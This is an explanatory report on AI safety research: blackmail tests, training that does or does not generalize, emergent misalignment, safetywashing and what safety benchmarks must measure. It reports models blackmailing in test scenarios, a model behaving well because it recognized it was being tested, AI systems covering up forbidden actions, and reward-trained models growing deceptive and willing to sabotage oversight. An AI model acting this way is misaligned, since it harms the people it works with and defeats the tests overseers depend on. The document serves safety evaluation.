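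Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of bad behavior. Training on imitation tests did not improve results on this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained one of its products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on imitation tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

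Training on the advice data taught a chatbot to answer users well, which looks like product work, but it also changed how the model acted when it had tools. The imitation tests look much more like safety work, but training on them mostly taught the model to pass the test. Training on acceptable answers can therefore make a model act more safely, at least if the answers explain why an action is right.

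The experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. They also warn that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

### Results that point the other way

Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI tried a similar method and found almost no improvement.

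OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, one on as many about AIs that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on good behavior did best and the one trained on bad behavior did worst. On more realistic conversations, those two versions did about equally well, and on tasks that required actions, the three did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the version trained on bad behavior behaved better than the one trained on good behavior.

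The two companies' results may differ because they used different methods. Anthropic's documents explained a whole character and the reasons behind it, and its later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an earlier study and deliberately left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. OpenAI acknowledges that it may also have used too few documents. Stories about good behavior are not a dependable remedy by themselves.

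Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In December, he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized badly, so their work conflicts with Lindsey's statement less than it first appears to. But they found their exception in older models, and Lindsey was writing after AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

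A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' internal workings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of misalignment because it could tell it was being tested. Training on imitation tests may have taught it what tests look like. Researchers can sometimes tell when a model has recognized a test by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

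The most encouraging recent evidence concerns failures that are already easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery, in small models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods largely preserved the models' general ability and worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, Anthropic notes that the audits are only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and that nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

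### Bad code, bad advice and bad conduct

Training can also generalize in harmful ways. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, called emergent misalignment, did not occur after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

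Researchers at OpenAI then found that training material other than code could have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect.

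To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features that researchers can try to interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behavior. The training apparently taught GPT-4o to play a bad character who gives bad advice about other subjects as well as cars.

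These experiments are some of the best evidence that content moderation and frontier safety are continuous. Wrong advice about brakes is an ordinary product defect, but people who remove it from training data may also be preventing the model from behaving maliciously in situations they never considered. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued on philosophical grounds that trivial and grave failures can have a common cause, and researchers found such a cause inside a model in these experiments.

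Moderation's usual tools may not prevent the effect, though. Wang and colleagues repeated the bad-advice experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Refusal training did seem to help when they used reinforcement learning on another model. Filtering training data by content also has limits. In the insecure-code experiment, a filter that checked only for flawed code would have treated the malicious examples and the teaching examples alike, although only the malicious ones made the model misaligned.

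Most of these tests also measured what a model said. Wang and colleagues asked 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a violent answer does not prove that the model would act violently if it had tools. When they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight in written scenarios, but not broadly malicious. That narrower effect is closer to what OpenAI later saw inside the company.

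The size of the effect is uncertain too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that reported rates depend on a small set of questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the threshold the researchers set. A model damaged by extra training may also give bad answers out of incompetence. They therefore built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, left out items too close to the training material, and compared most of the harmful training sets with harmless answers to the same prompts. Training on the harmless answers produced almost no misalignment, so the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways.

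*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical of quick cures. The researchers also produced misalignment with narrow training, and at first a few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately. But the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the effect of training on insecure code. Their experiment may not have had the same flaw, but such a quick cure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

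### Measuring safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure how vulnerable a benchmark is to safetywashing, a problem Harding and Kirk-Giannini later warned about. If a larger or better-trained model automatically scores higher on a "safety" benchmark, a company can raise its score without doing any safety work.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chatbots on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each safety benchmark as on capability.

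Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Capability score | Moral knowledge quiz | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 40% | 60% |
| B | −1 | 55% | 80% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 45% |
| D | 2 | 80% | 70% |
| E | 3 | 75% | 50% |

The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, and with $d$ as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

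On the quiz, only D and E change places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. A developer could improve its quiz score just by building a more capable model. On resisting attacks, the squared rank differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −0.3, so a developer would not expect greater capability to help.

The real results varied widely, and about half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability:

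| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | −81% to −88% |

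Scores on ETHICS correlated with general ability about as closely as scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (about 82%). The result for MT-Bench supports Dai's complaint that training on people's preferences is largely product development.

More capable models scored worse on tests of sycophancy and on WMDP. Like the tests in frontier safety frameworks, WMDP measures a dangerous ability. A developer would therefore have to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge to improve a model's score, and could not do so by building a generally better product.

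A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that understands morality better may sometimes behave better. Even a test of random guessing would have a low correlation, so a low correlation alone does not show that a benchmark is good. The figures come from models more than two years old, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations. Ren and colleagues recommended that developers recheck them as training changes.

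Several later experiments control for capability directly. OpenAI confirmed that its three versions were about equally good at science questions and programming before comparing their behavior. Chen and colleagues' agents had to reduce bad behavior while largely preserving general ability. Domingues and colleagues track capability because a loss of ability can make a model look malicious, which is the opposite of Ren and colleagues' concern. A more capable model may also be better at noticing that it is being tested, so its score could rise with capability even if its behavior outside tests did not improve.

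### Chatbot filters on Bluesky

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* bears on the related question of whether tools made for AI safety can do ordinary moderation. Its researchers labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and compared two safety filters with the general models related to them. The figures for 1,000 randomly chosen posts were:

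| Model | Posts flagged | Rule-breaking posts caught | Flags that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, with its own rules | 11.5% | 42% | 9% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard, with Bluesky's rules | 7.5% | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, the general model | 6.7% | 83% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, with Bluesky's rules | 34.2% | 96% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Mistral, the general model | 9.7% | 88% | 22% | 0.35 |

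The F1 score combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are high. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22, and the best general model, a version of Gemini, scored 0.60. On posts that Bluesky had flagged, Shieldstral did as well as Mistral.

The study shows that giving a specialized filter new rules may not be enough to adapt it to different material. The exact scores are less certain, because only about 27 of the random posts broke the rules. Llama Guard is also much smaller than Llama 4, which may explain part of the gap.

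The study does not show that moderation and frontier safety are different tasks, because both filters are moderation tools that judge what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer. Neither has to detect when an agent leaves its sandbox or exceeds its instructions. The researchers tested the models only on social media posts, so the filters might still beat general models at judging chatbot conversations, the job their makers intended. If anything, the general models' success slightly favors continuity between moderation and frontier safety, because a model that can apply a long policy could in principle apply one about obscene posts or one about weapons.

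### What a safety benchmark has to measure

To count as frontier safety, a benchmark has to reveal something that ordinary quality testing would miss. Testing for behavior that customers would dislike is not enough, because a chatbot that blackmails its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

Safety tests should above all measure what a model does when causing harm would help it finish its task, even though nobody has asked for anything harmful. The blackmail tests measure this, which a list of forbidden questions can't do. The test situations also have to differ from those in the model's training, or a developer may repeat the mistake Anthropic made with Sonnet 4.5. The developer should also compare models of similar ability and repeat the test after later training, since OpenAI found that even effects closely related to its documents tended to fade.

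It is harder to make sure that the model isn't behaving well only because it is being tested. In one test, OpenAI had the model continue real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from points where earlier models had tended to deceive. Such tests are probably harder to recognize than a contrived scenario about an affair, but they cover only situations that have already come up.

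The benchmark also has to account for rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the usual statistical rule, or 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Few companies would hold back a writing assistant because 0.3% of its answers were rude, but the same rate of break-ins would be intolerable. A safety benchmark therefore needs many more tests than a product benchmark, or some way to search for the worst cases, and it should report the highest failure rate consistent with its results.

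### Finding on tests 2 and 4

The second test is whether the danger can come from the model itself. The work on blackmail clearly meets this test, because nobody in those scenarios asks the model to do anything wrong. The work on emergent misalignment also meets it, although a person has to supply the bad training data. The work on Bluesky filters does not meet it, because the harmful posts come from users.

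The fourth test requires measured ability and claims that could turn out to be false. These experiments pass it more clearly than most company policies do, because researchers reported failures and other teams challenged some of the results. A benchmark score alone is weaker evidence and passes only as a claim about the situations tested. A developer who uses it to claim that a model is safe in general needs evidence that the model behaves the same way in other situations.
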